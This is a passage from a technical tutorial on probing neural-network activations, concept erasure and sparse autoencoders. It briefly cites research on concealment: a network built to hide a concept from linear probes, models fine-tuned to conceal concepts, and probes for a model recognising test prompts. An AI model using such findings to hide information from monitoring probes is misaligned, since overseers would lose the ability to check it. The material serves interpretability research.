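The vectors q₁, q₂ and so on are perpendicular axes, called eigenvectors. Each number λ, called an eigenvalue, is the weight on the squared position along its axis. If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, the boundary is an ellipsoid, with one class inside and the other outside. If the signs are mixed, the boundary is a saddle-like surface. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the probe's output depends mostly on the position along that axis.

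Here, the largest eigenvalue in magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the size of the next. Because it is negative, the score falls as a text moves away from zero along that axis in either direction. A text's position on this axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

The entrant compared the axis with the directions the linear probes had found for the other seven properties. Its cosine similarity with the "food" direction was 0.87, where 1 means identical directions. For the final test, the entrant replaced the fitted quadratic with the squared projection onto the food direction, which predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. The same line therefore encodes two properties. The sign of the projection shows whether the text mentions food, and a small magnitude indicates that it mentions a country. The four combinations of food and country were almost equally common among the 1,500 texts, so a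 correlation between the two properties does not explain this result.

A second entrant described the geometry as a dartboard. This entrant trained a network that first reduced the 64 numbers with a learned projection, which, unlike PCA, was fitted to the country labels. The accuracy was 94.7% with one dimension and 97.3% with two, compared with 96.7% for a probe on all 64. In the two-dimensional projection, texts that mention a country lie near the centre and the others lie further out. The angle around the centre identified food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but carried no information about whether a text mentions a country.

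The two accounts are compatible, because a dartboard seen from the edge is a line with the bullseye in the middle. The plane seems to be the better description, though the first entrant's single axis is a good approximation. Adding the second dimension halved the error rate. The second entrant also calculated which small changes to the activations would most affect the network's own output for "country", and 97.3% of the variation in these changes lay in two dimensions.

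The linear probe also failed at only one point in the network. The layer computes weighted sums and then sets the negative ones to zero. Before they were set to zero, a linear probe could read "country" well, mostly from 53 units that were negative for nearly every text. Zeroing these units removed the linear copy but left "country" encoded in the distance from the centre. The next layer converted this distance back into a form a linear probe could read, using units that each respond to outward movement in a different direction.

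The second entrant suspected that BlueDot had deliberately trained the network to hide "country" from linear probes at this layer. The puzzle shows that a quadratic probe can easily detect a concept that a linear probe cannot, but it doesn't show how often this happens in networks that weren't designed to hide a concept.

### Values stored by magnitude

In an earlier example, which arose in ordinary training, neural probes failed too. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to memorise up to nine random symbols and repeat them. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and stores everything it retains in a single list of numbers, called its state. Giving each combination of the 30 symbols and nine positions its own direction would take roughly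 300 directions, but the smallest networks had only 48 or 64 dimensions.

These networks used the same direction for a symbol in every position and encoded the position by its size. In a simplified version that the researchers built by hand, each symbol has 0.4 times the weight of the one before. The sequence b, a, c becomes

h = b + 0.4a + 0.16c,

where each letter stands for the vector of that symbol. The first symbol dominates, because all the later ones together weigh less than it does. The network outputs b, receives b as its next input, and subtracts it from the state. Now a dominates, and the process repeats. The researchers compared this to peeling an onion.

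Researchers trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final state of networks with 64 dimensions. A linear probe had an accuracy of 0.01, and a neural network that predicted all the positions at once had 0.04. A probe designed to peel the sequence, by repeatedly finding the largest symbol and subtracting it, reached 0.97. The standard probes were not simply too weak, because a linear probe reached 0.89 on networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as input. Those networks could not peel, so they learned a different encoding.

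Csordás and colleagues found the onion encoding by inspecting the network's gates, which control how much of each new input enters the state. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually and together, which suggested that later symbols were entering at smaller scales. They would not have found this encoding with a generic probe. Linear probes could read the encodings in their larger networks, with an accuracy of 0.99 at 1,024 dimensions. They suspected that onion-like encodings could also occur in transformers, where many concepts have to share relatively few dimensions, but did not test this.

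### Checks against false success

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model encodes a concept when the probe has learned the concept from its training labels or relied on something correlated with it. Researchers use several checks, each of which rules out a different explanation for the probe's accuracy.

The first is to retrain the probe on random labels, as Hewitt and Liang did with parts of speech. They call this a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Reducing their neural network probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 percentage points. Training on fewer examples also helped. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

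Measuring selectivity can change a conclusion about where a model encodes a concept. In ELMo, the older language model that Hewitt and Liang studied, a linear probe for parts of speech was 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was 26.0 points on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes it easier to identify the word, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

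A control task has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. Pimentel and colleagues objected that giving each word one fixed random label creates an unnatural task, since a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve such a task is to memorise the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to a different shortcut. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by learning only the position. One control gives every position its own random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average AUC of 0.284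 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

Accuracy doesn't show how hard a probe had to work to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without any help from a probe, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible values. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

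L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations encode the concept in a simple way, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total is short. If the probe has to memorise, it predicts badly for longer and the total is long. An alternative version of the method charges directly for the information in the probe's weights.

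The difference shows most clearly on ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context. A neural probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), because a word determines its random label completely but its part of speech only partly. But the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones. On the first layer above the word vectors, the random labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the word vectors with ten probe designs. Eight of them were more accurate on the random labels, but the real labels had a shorter description length with all ten.

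Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained network. Random weights still pass on a lot of information about the input, so a probe may succeed even if training has contributed nothing. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's upper layers with an untrained network but kept its word vectors, a linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, close to the results for the trained layers. In a similar comparison by Voita and Titov, accuracy was 95.7% for the untrained network and 97.8% for the trained one, but encoding the labels took 294 kilobits with the untrained network and 192 with the trained one. Training had made parts of speech considerably easier to extract, even though accuracy barely changed.

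A text-only baseline doesn't use the network at all. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its difference-of-means probes for test-like prompts with random directions that have similar statistics, and with simple rules based on the prompt's length or the presence of special tokens. If a rule about length works as well as the probe, the probe's score isn't evidence that the model has a concept of testing. The model might still have one, but showing that would require examples in which length doesn't predict the label.

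Finally, the examples in the final test should come from families of inputs that are absent from the probe's training data. A random split is not enough if the training and test examples share a feature that is irrelevant to the concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies 20 fine-tuned versions of a language model, each trained to conceal one of five concepts. Linear probes identified the hidden concept very well, but activations from the same version appeared in both the training and the test data. The paper acknowledges that the probes may partly have recognised the version. Testing the probes on versions left out of training would settle whether they did. For a concept such as testing, whole formats and data sets should be left out, because Devbunova's first probe had learned to recognise a benchmark's format.

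### Reading the pattern of results

With these checks in place, the scores of the different probes can be read together.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Every probe does well, and the linear probe does much worse on random labels | A flat boundary is enough | Keep the linear probe |
| The linear probe is near chance and the quadratic probe does well | The encoding uses distance from a centre, size regardless of sign, or a product | Look at the largest eigenvalues and their axes |
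| Only the neural network does well | The encoding has a more complicated shape, or PCA discarded part of it before the quadratic fit | Try more components or a learned projection |
| The neural network does about as well on random labels | The probe can memorise the inputs | Use fewer hidden units and compare description lengths |
| The probe does well until it meets a new family of inputs | It relies on a cue that accompanies the concept only in the training families | Train on several families and hold out another |
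| Every probe is near chance | The concept may be absent, or encoded in a form that none of them can read | Try other layers and token positions, and probes built for a specific encoding |

Real results are often less clear than those of the puzzle. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tries to predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will succeed. When an open model from OpenAI used a lot of reasoning, linear probes had an AUC of 0.64 and neural probes 0.76. The paper suggests that reasoning moves part of the signal into a non-linear form. But when the probes predicted the model's success rate instead, the neural ones deteriorated more than the linear ones. Success may depend on reasoning that the model has not yet done, in which case no probe could fully predict it at that point.

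A concept may still be encoded in a model's activations when every probe tested fails to detect it. *PoolBench* (2026) compares ways of combining the activations of many tokens into one vector and tests linear and neural probes on the results in three language models. Both kinds of probe easily detect concepts to do with vocabulary and style, but they stay near chance on some concepts to do with syntax. The paper concludes that a more expressive probe would not detect these syntactic concepts either. That conclusion is too strong, because the neural probes of Csordás and colleagues also scored near zero on states that held the whole sequence. Syntax also depends on word order, and combining the tokens into one vector may have removed that information before any probe could use it.

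## Finding the whole subspace and checking what lies outside it

The direction found by a successful probe may capture only part of the information about a concept in the activations, as happened with gender in BERT. Deleting the concept, or measuring how many dimensions it occupies, requires finding the other directions that encode it.

### A perfect probe that misses part of the concept

Suppose that an activation has only two entries:

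x₁ = z + e
x₂ = e

Here z is the concept, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and e is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear probe can compute x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and equals z, so its direction is (1, −1). Projecting out this direction leaves only the position along (1, 1), which is proportional to x₁ + x₂ = z + 2e. The sign of this sum still matches z about 69% of the time.

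Now suppose we remove the difference of means instead. The average activation is (1, 0) when z is +1 and (−1, 0) when z is −1, so the difference lies along the first axis. Removing that axis leaves x₂, which is pure noise, so a new probe can do no better than chance. Yet this direction is worse than the other for reading out z, because the sign of x₁ matches z only 84% of the time.

The entry x₂ contains no information about z. The probe gives it as much weight as x₁ only because it helps cancel the noise. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* warns that the weight on an electrode may reflect noise to filter out as well as relevance to the task. *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations* recovers the underlying pattern by multiplying the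 weights by the covariance matrix of the training data, which records how the entries vary together. In our example this matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the difference of means.

### Equal class means defeat linear probes

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can improve on a constant guess if and only if the class means differ. The example follows this general rule.

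To see why, suppose that all the classes have the same mean activation. Any linear score wᵀx + b then has the same average in every class. Probes normally train on a convex loss, such as the logistic or squared loss, and the average of a convex loss over a set of scores is never lower than the loss at their average. A constant score equal to that shared average therefore does at least as well as the probe. If the means of two classes differ, some direction correlates with the label, and adding a small multiple of the activation's component along that direction to the best constant score lowers the loss.

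The rule applies to loss and doesn't quite extend to accuracy or AUC. For example, suppose one class always sits at 0, while the other sits at −1 two-thirds of the time and at +2 one-third of the time. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression learns a slope of zero, but a threshold at −0.5 would pick out two-thirds of the second class with no false positives. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that equal means don't make every linear score uninformative as measured by AUC, although a fully trained linear probe will have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure.

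The rule also determines how many directions must be removed. With k classes, the differences between one class mean and the others give k − 1 vectors. Removing the directions they span makes all the means coincide, so it is never necessary to remove more than k − 1 directions. Fewer are enough if the means lie in a lower-dimensional space. On the idealised weekday ring, for example, the seven means lie in one plane, so removing two directions is enough. If the means in a real model differ along six dimensions, removing the ring's plane leaves four dimensions from which a linear probe can still predict something about the day.

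Removing one direction, the difference of means, is always enough to stop linear probes from detecting a yes-or-no concept. So if researchers had to remove a dozen probe directions before a new probe failed, that number reflects their procedure and doesn't show that the concept is multi-dimensional. A yes-or-no concept can still occupy more than one dimension. In BlueDot's puzzle, the encoding of whether a text mentions a country occupied a plane, yet texts that mention a country had almost the same average activation as texts that don't, so there was hardly anything for a linear method to remove.

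A yes-or-no concept can take up several dimensions in a linear sense if the difference of means changes with the kind of input. For example, true and false statements might differ along one direction in geography and another in arithmetic. Removing the average difference could then leave truth readable within each subject. For two kinds of input, He and colleagues show that making the means coincide within both can require removing two directions. By the same argument, m kinds of input can require removing m directions.

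### From repeated projection to LEACE

The older way to remove a concept is iterative nullspace projection. Researchers train a linear probe, project out its direction, train another probe on what remains, and continue until a new probe fails. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) traces the method back to work that projected out a classifier's direction only once. In our example, the first round removes (1, −1). The second probe finds z + 2e along (1, 1), and projecting out that direction removes the rest of the concept along with everything else in the activations.

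LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, computes one correction directly:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix, and P is a projection. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). This "whitens" the activations, so that they vary equally in all directions and no two coordinates correlate.
2. Find the directions along which the whitened class means differ, and use P to keep only the part of the activation that lies in them.
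3. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) to undo the whitening, and subtract the result from the original activation.

In the example, this gives r(x) = x − (x₁ − x₂)·(1, 0) = (e, e). LEACE reads the concept with the best probe, x₁ − x₂, and subtracts it along the difference of means, (1, 0). The formula therefore incorporates Yao, Li and Liu's distinction between how to read a concept and where its values lie. Because the reading and removal directions differ, the projection is oblique, so it doesn't move points at right angles to what it leaves behind.

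LEACE also changes the activations as little as possible, in average squared distance, for a map that equalises the class means using a matrix multiplication and a shift. In the example, the average squared distance is 1, compared with 2 for deleting x₁.

| What we remove | Inside the removed part | Correct | Outside it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | z | 100% | z + 2e | 69% |
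| Difference of means | z + e | 84% | e | 50% |
| LEACE's oblique part | z | 100% | (e, e) | 50% |

### Retention and leakage in real models

Naowarat and colleagues measured the same two quantities in BERT and HuBERT. *Retention* is the accuracy of a new linear probe trained on the part of the activation inside an estimated subspace, and it should be as high as the accuracy of a probe trained on the whole activation. *Leakage* is the accuracy of a new probe trained on the part outside the subspace, and it should be no better than always guessing the most common class.

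They compared five ways to estimate the subspace, plus a random subspace. The first takes the span of a logistic regression classifier's weights. The second uses another classifier, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds directions along which the classes are far apart relative to the spread within each class. The third uses the class means, the fourth uses the covariance between activations and labels, and the fifth is LEACE. The BERT experiment used biographies labelled by gender (2 classes) and profession (28), and the HuBERT experiment used recordings labelled by phone, or speech sound (39), and speaker (40). Each cell below gives retention, then leakage, in per cent.

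| Estimator | Gender (BERT) | Profession (BERT) | Phone (HuBERT) | Speaker (HuBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 99.1 / 53.5 | 74.7 / 30.0 | 87.8 / 7.8 | 79.9 / 2.7 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| LDA | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| Class means | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| Covariance with labels | 99.1 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
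| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
| Random | 60.3 / 99.1 | 53.4 / 74.3 | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |

The results follow the same pattern as the two-entry example. The classifiers find subspaces with high retention but leave a lot of information about the concept outside them. The methods based on means leave much less outside, but they are worse read-outs for three of the four concepts. LEACE's retention is always within 0.1 points of LDA's, and its leakage always equals that of the covariance method. This is expected from the algebra, because LEACE reads along LDA's directions and removes along the covariance method's.

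More than one subspace can therefore have high retention. Naowarat and colleagues concluded this from the gender directions that logistic regression and LEACE found. The covariance method gives clearer evidence because its direction is the difference of means. LEACE reads its subspace through an oblique projection and may be using much the same weights as a classifier.

This matters for research on the geometry of concepts. Several studies have found a subspace with a classifier and then described its shape, or its angle to another concept's subspace. If a different subspace holds the same information, the description may not apply to it. Naowarat and colleagues seem right to argue that researchers should check for leakage before interpreting a subspace's structure.

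High retention isn't always evidence that a subspace is specific to the concept. In another study, which fine-tuned BERT to classify professions, a random 28-dimensional subspace predicted profession with 84.1% accuracy, the same as the whole activation. Fine-tuning had made profession so prominent that almost any part of the activation was enough to predict it. A claimed concept subspace should therefore beat a random subspace of the same size, a comparison that takes little compute.

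### What else is in the subspace

Two further measures are probe error rates on a second concept. *Purity* is the error rate inside the subspace, so higher is better. *Interference* is the error rate outside it, which shows how much damage the removal did.

Erasing gender from BERT with LEACE raised the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, but erasing profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The two subspaces overlap, but the gender subspace has only one dimension, so removing it takes away little of the information a probe uses to distinguish 28 professions. Testing only the effect of erasing gender on profession would have made the concepts look separate.

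The profession subspace that the researchers estimated from class means was the least pure. A probe could predict gender from it with an error rate of only 0.8%, although they had used only profession labels to estimate it. So if a model's "profession subspace" affects its output, the gender information in it could be responsible.

### New examples and new classes

By design, LEACE leaks nothing to a linear probe on the data used to fit it. The leakage in the table arises because Naowarat and colleagues used separate sets of examples to estimate each subspace, train the probes and test them. Earlier work on erasure often used the same examples for the first two steps. With separate sets, a probe still identified gender with 58.6% accuracy after LEACE, compared with 53.5% for guessing. In the fine-tuned BERT, accuracy reached 68.5%.

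Sampling error is part of the explanation. The means of a finite sample differ slightly from the true means, so equalising the sample means leaves a small difference between the true ones. He and colleagues show that for a strong concept, the squared size of this remaining difference in whitened space scales with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used to fit the eraser.

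A more basic problem with speaker identity is that a subspace estimated from some people may not work for others. Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from one group of 40 people and tested it on another 40. The k − 1 rule guarantees that 39 directions are enough for the first group, but the means of new people need not lie in the subspace those directions span. When the researchers estimated the subspace from the test group instead, leakage fell to 2.7%, the level expected from guessing.

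Using more speakers helped, but with 1,172 people and a 40-dimensional subspace, retention was still only 60.9% and leakage was 39.7%. Expanding the subspace to 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions raised retention to 77.4% and reduced leakage to 6.9%. However, the subspace was no longer specific to speakers, because a probe inside it could identify phones with an error rate of 30.2%. At 700 dimensions, leakage fell to 3.7%, but removing the subspace tripled the error rate for phones, from about 12% to 36.6%. Naowarat and colleagues expect similar trouble with other concepts that have no fixed list of values, such as faces or languages. The 39 phones, which were the same for every speaker, were much easier to confine to a subspace.

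### What survives linear erasure

Linear probes fail when two classes have the same mean, but the classes can still differ in spread or shape. He et al. tested how much this matters in four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. They erased one attribute of each pair with LEACE and then tried to predict it. A linear probe scored an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit the eraser. On new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 depending on the model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

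So a researcher who checked the erasure only with linear probes would miss most of what remained. LEACE had removed one direction out of 768, and many other properties of a face correlate with the erased one. A neural probe may be combining those properties, as the previous section's warnings about strong probes suggest, so its success doesn't show that the image models kept a separate, non-linear copy of each attribute.

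Linear information can also survive inside subgroups. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays. They wanted to keep the diagnosis of a collapsed lung but hide whether the patient had a chest tube, a treatment for it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

Suppose that along some axis, images with a collapsed lung average 1 and the others average 0, and that the tube has no effect. Images with a tube then average 0.88 and images without one average 0.11, because tubes are more common among patients with a collapsed lung. An eraser that equalises these averages and keeps the diagnosis readable must remove the 0.77 gap. In the simplest case, it shifts all tube images down by 0.77, whatever the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube images then average 0.77 lower than the rest, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can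 identify them.

In the real data, the best probe tested identified tubes among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUC of 0.870 before LEACE and 0.771 after it. Across all patients, a probe without access to the diagnosis reached 0.804, compared with 0.886 for guessing from the diagnosis alone. An auditor who compared only those two numbers would wrongly conclude that the activations contained no information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis provides. The erasure also made the diagnosis harder to recover from the activations, lowering a linear probe's AUC from 0.907 to 0.731.

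He and colleagues then tried a variant of LEACE that equalises the means of images with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis, which requires removing up to two directions. The AUC for the diagnosis was 0.865, and tubes were about as detectable as before, at 0.767. To rule out sampling error, they also fitted both erasers on the same activations they tested. A linear probe given the diagnosis still reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups after LEACE, but only 0.502 and 0.483 after the variant. Neural probes could still detect tubes after either method.

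The same check would suit language models. If the false statements in a data set are mostly about medicine and the true ones mostly about geography, a claim to have removed information about truth from the activations should hold within each topic as well as overall.

Some linear erasers make a concept easier for non-linear probes to extract. EleutherAI, a research group that develops LEACE, warns that this can happen with a version that uses each example's true label. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 for 60% of class A and 40% of class B, and 0 otherwise. Guessing the class from this entry is right 60% of the time. Subtracting each class's own mean leaves class A with the values 0.4 and −0.6, and class B with 0.6 and −0.4. Both means are now zero, but every value identifies the class. He and colleagues saw this happen when they used labels to subtract the average effect of the chest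 tube. The AUC of neural probes within diagnoses rose 0.066 to 0.142 above its level on unedited activations.

### Removing what non-linear probes can read

An eraser can stop non-linear probes as well only if it makes the whole distribution of activations the same in every class. LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), does this with an orthogonal projection, so it still yields a subspace that researchers can study. It assumes that one subspace contains all the information about the concept.

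Training needs a number that is zero only when two distributions match. LEOPARD scores the similarity of two activations as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones, and then computes

(average k within class 1) + (average k within class 2) − 2 × (average k between the classes).

If the classes have the same distribution, a point is on average as similar to the other class as to its own, and the terms cancel. In the antipodal pair, "no" is at 0 and "yes" is split evenly between −1 and +1. Both means are 0, so LEACE would leave the activations unchanged. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 1 within "no", 0.57 within "yes" and 0.61 between them. The total is 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, so LEOPARD would have something to reduce.

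The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of everything else, and Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single setting is best. The number of dimensions discarded depends partly on how much leakage the user will tolerate, so it is an imperfect measure of how many dimensions the concept occupies. Saillenfest and Lemberger also offer a two-stage version that first removes k − 1 directions with an orthogonal form of LEACE, because matching distributions approximately doesn't guarantee that the means match.

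Other methods give up on subspaces. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that turns the activation x into a new vector u, and a decoder that rebuilds x from u and the concept's value c. They minimise

‖x − decoder(u, c)‖² + λ × (statistical dependence between u and c).

Since the decoder receives c separately, u doesn't have to store it, and the second term penalises storing it there. Everything else about x has to stay in u, or the reconstruction will be less accurate.

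They tested this on BERT activations for biographies. With gender accuracy at about 56%, close to guessing, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, kept 56%, or 61% when it could also use the profession labels. On activations from a Llama model, the new method had a profession accuracy of about 81%, but gender accuracy was still around 63%, so the erasure was less complete. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and u is fully independent of c, then u holds no information about the concept and keeps all the other information in the activation. They don't prove that training will meet these conditions.

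Probes can again test whether such a method has worked in practice. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, suggest checking whether a flexible probe can fit even its own training labels, which is a stricter test than accuracy on new examples. Their probe was a network with five hidden layers. A low training score suggests that activations from different classes now lie almost on top of one another, though a bigger network or longer training might still tell them apart. A high score means little, because large probes can memorise their training labels.

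### The price of perfect erasure

However good the method, erasing a concept completely costs some other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a bound. Let x be the activation, a the concept and u the erased activation, computed from x alone. Write I for mutual information and H for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. If u carries no information about a, then

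I(u; x) = I(u; x | a) ≤ H(x | a).

In other words, u can retain at most the uncertainty about x that remains once we know a.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely activations, half of them in each class. Identifying one takes 10 bits, or 9 if we already know the class, so perfect erasure can keep at most 9 bits. We can reach this limit by pairing each activation in one class with an activation in the other and mapping both to the same output. The output then contains no information about the class, but we can identify the original activation from the output and the class together, as Simai and colleagues' decoder has to do. If we keep 9.5 bits, at least half a bit of information about the class must leak.

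Losing only one bit out of ten depends on the two classes pairing up neatly, which real classes rarely do. When activations have different probabilities in the two classes, some of them have to be split across several partners. Finding the best split is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, though a simple greedy one comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many activations and that none occurs in both classes, and the bound may not be achievable for a given data set.

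The bound also weights all bits equally, although a user usually cares about particular ones. In the X-ray data, the diagnosis alone predicts a chest tube with an AUC of 0.886. If activations preserve the diagnosis perfectly, a classifier can therefore predict the chest tube from them at least that well, regardless of the eraser used. Simai and colleagues' guarantee avoids this conflict by assuming that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping.

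However, some of the damage comes from how the activations are laid out, and researchers can reduce that part. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, adapt Naowarat and colleagues' interference measure. They erase one concept with LEACE and measure what fraction of its advantage over guessing a probe for another concept loses. They then train a transformation of the activations to lower this fraction before applying an existing eraser. Accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier did worst rose by an average of 21.89 points, while leakage stayed about the same.

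## Finding subspaces without labels

Probes and erasers need examples labelled with the values of a concept. If researchers don't know which concept to label, or what its values are, they have to look for structure in the activations alone. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a single direction, so the SAE tends to split a concept that occupies a plane or larger subspace into many features. Researchers can try to regroup these features afterwards, or train a different kind of dictionary that keeps the concept together.

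### Why an SAE splits up a ring

An SAE describes each activation x by a list of strengths z₁, z₂, …, one for each dictionary feature, most of which are zero. An encoder computes the strengths by multiplying x by a matrix, adding constants and setting negative results to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary directions d₁, d₂, …, each of length one, to minimise the average of

‖x − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

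The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, and λ sets the balance between them. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation.

Feature strengths can't be negative, so two features can reach only the wedge between their directions. Representing a whole ring centred on zero therefore takes at least three features, although two perpendicular directions would be enough to describe its plane if strengths could be negative.

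Three evenly spaced features can reconstruct every point on the ring exactly, but adding more can lower the penalty. With four evenly spaced features, a point halfway between two of them needs a strength of 0.71 on each, which gives a penalty of 1.41λ. A feature pointing straight at that point would reduce the penalty to λ. The highest penalty for any point on the ring is 1.08λ with eight features and 1.02λ with sixteen. These reductions shrink quickly, so the SAE eventually lowers its loss more by using its remaining features for other concepts. By then many features cover the ring, each nearly parallel to its neighbours. With sixteen, the cosine similarity between neighbours is 0.92.

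A tight limit on the number of active features can have a stronger effect. If only one feature can be active at a time, it takes 32 features to reconstruct every point on the ring to within 0.1, and 63 to do so to within 0.05.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended this argument to more dimensions. Suppose that a concept occupies dᵢ dimensions, that its activations have length t, and that at most k features can be active for it at once. If k is smaller than dᵢ, reconstructing every value to within ε takes at least

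C · (t/ε)^((dᵢ − k)/k)

features, where C depends on dᵢ, k and how much of the subspace the values fill. For k = 1 and an error of one tenth of t, the part after C is 10 for a plane, 100 for three dimensions and 100,000 for six. So the number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension. But once k reaches dᵢ, a set of dᵢ perpendicular directions is enough, provided that strengths can be negative.

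This last condition matters because SAEs often allow 64 or more active features per activation. Those features must represent all the concepts present, but a plane needs only two or three of them. The bound also assumes that the values fill a solid patch of directions in the subspace. A thin curve winding through six dimensions does not fill such a patch, so the number of single features needed to cover it grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

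In artificial data, Dalili and Mahdavi found that when they lowered the limit on active features from 64 to 32, the number of features carrying most of a 16-dimensional concept rose from 32 to 647. For a 4-dimensional concept, it stayed near 8. The counts of 32 and 8 are about twice the number of dimensions in each concept, as expected if the SAE used a pair of opposite features for each axis.

They also proved that the penalty favours splitting even without a tight limit. If a concept's values are spread evenly over a sphere and the dictionary already has perpendicular directions that span the concept's subspace, adding any other direction in that subspace lowers the loss, as long as λ is not too large. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

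In Mistral 7B, 77 SAE features were selected because they responded to the names of months. The twelve that contributed most to the representation of the months accounted for only 28% of the 77 features' total strength on month names. Someone examining these features one at a time would have trouble recognising that they jointly represent the months as a single ring.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

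Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved encoding:

- *Capture*: the same small group of features reconstructs every value of the concept, and the group has no more features than the subspace has dimensions.
- *Shattering*: each feature is active on its own stretch of the encoding, with little overlap.
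- *Dilution*: several overlapping features are active at each point, and the whole group is much larger than the number of dimensions.

They call shattering and dilution two forms of *tiling*, by analogy with place cells in the brain, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular location.

Capture is provably possible if the encoding lies in a k-dimensional subspace, the dictionary contains k features that span exactly this subspace, and the absolute cosine similarity between any two features in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE also reconstructs the encoding with a small error, an idealised decoder can reconstruct it from those k features alone, with an error of the same order.

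These conditions are hard to meet. For a plane, the cosine limit is 1/3, so the lines along any two features must be more than 70 degrees apart. Near-parallel features on a ring violate this. The three features that a standard SAE needs for a ring centred on zero also violate it, because among any three lines in a plane, two are at most 60 degrees apart. The idealised decoder avoids this problem by allowing negative strengths. The theorem therefore describes what a suitable dictionary would make possible, but it is not evidence that training will find one.

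To test what training finds, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. They placed each shape in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and made each activation by adding one random point from each of four shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 active features. For each shape, they measured how much of its variation the SAE could reconstruct with about as many features as the shape has dimensions.

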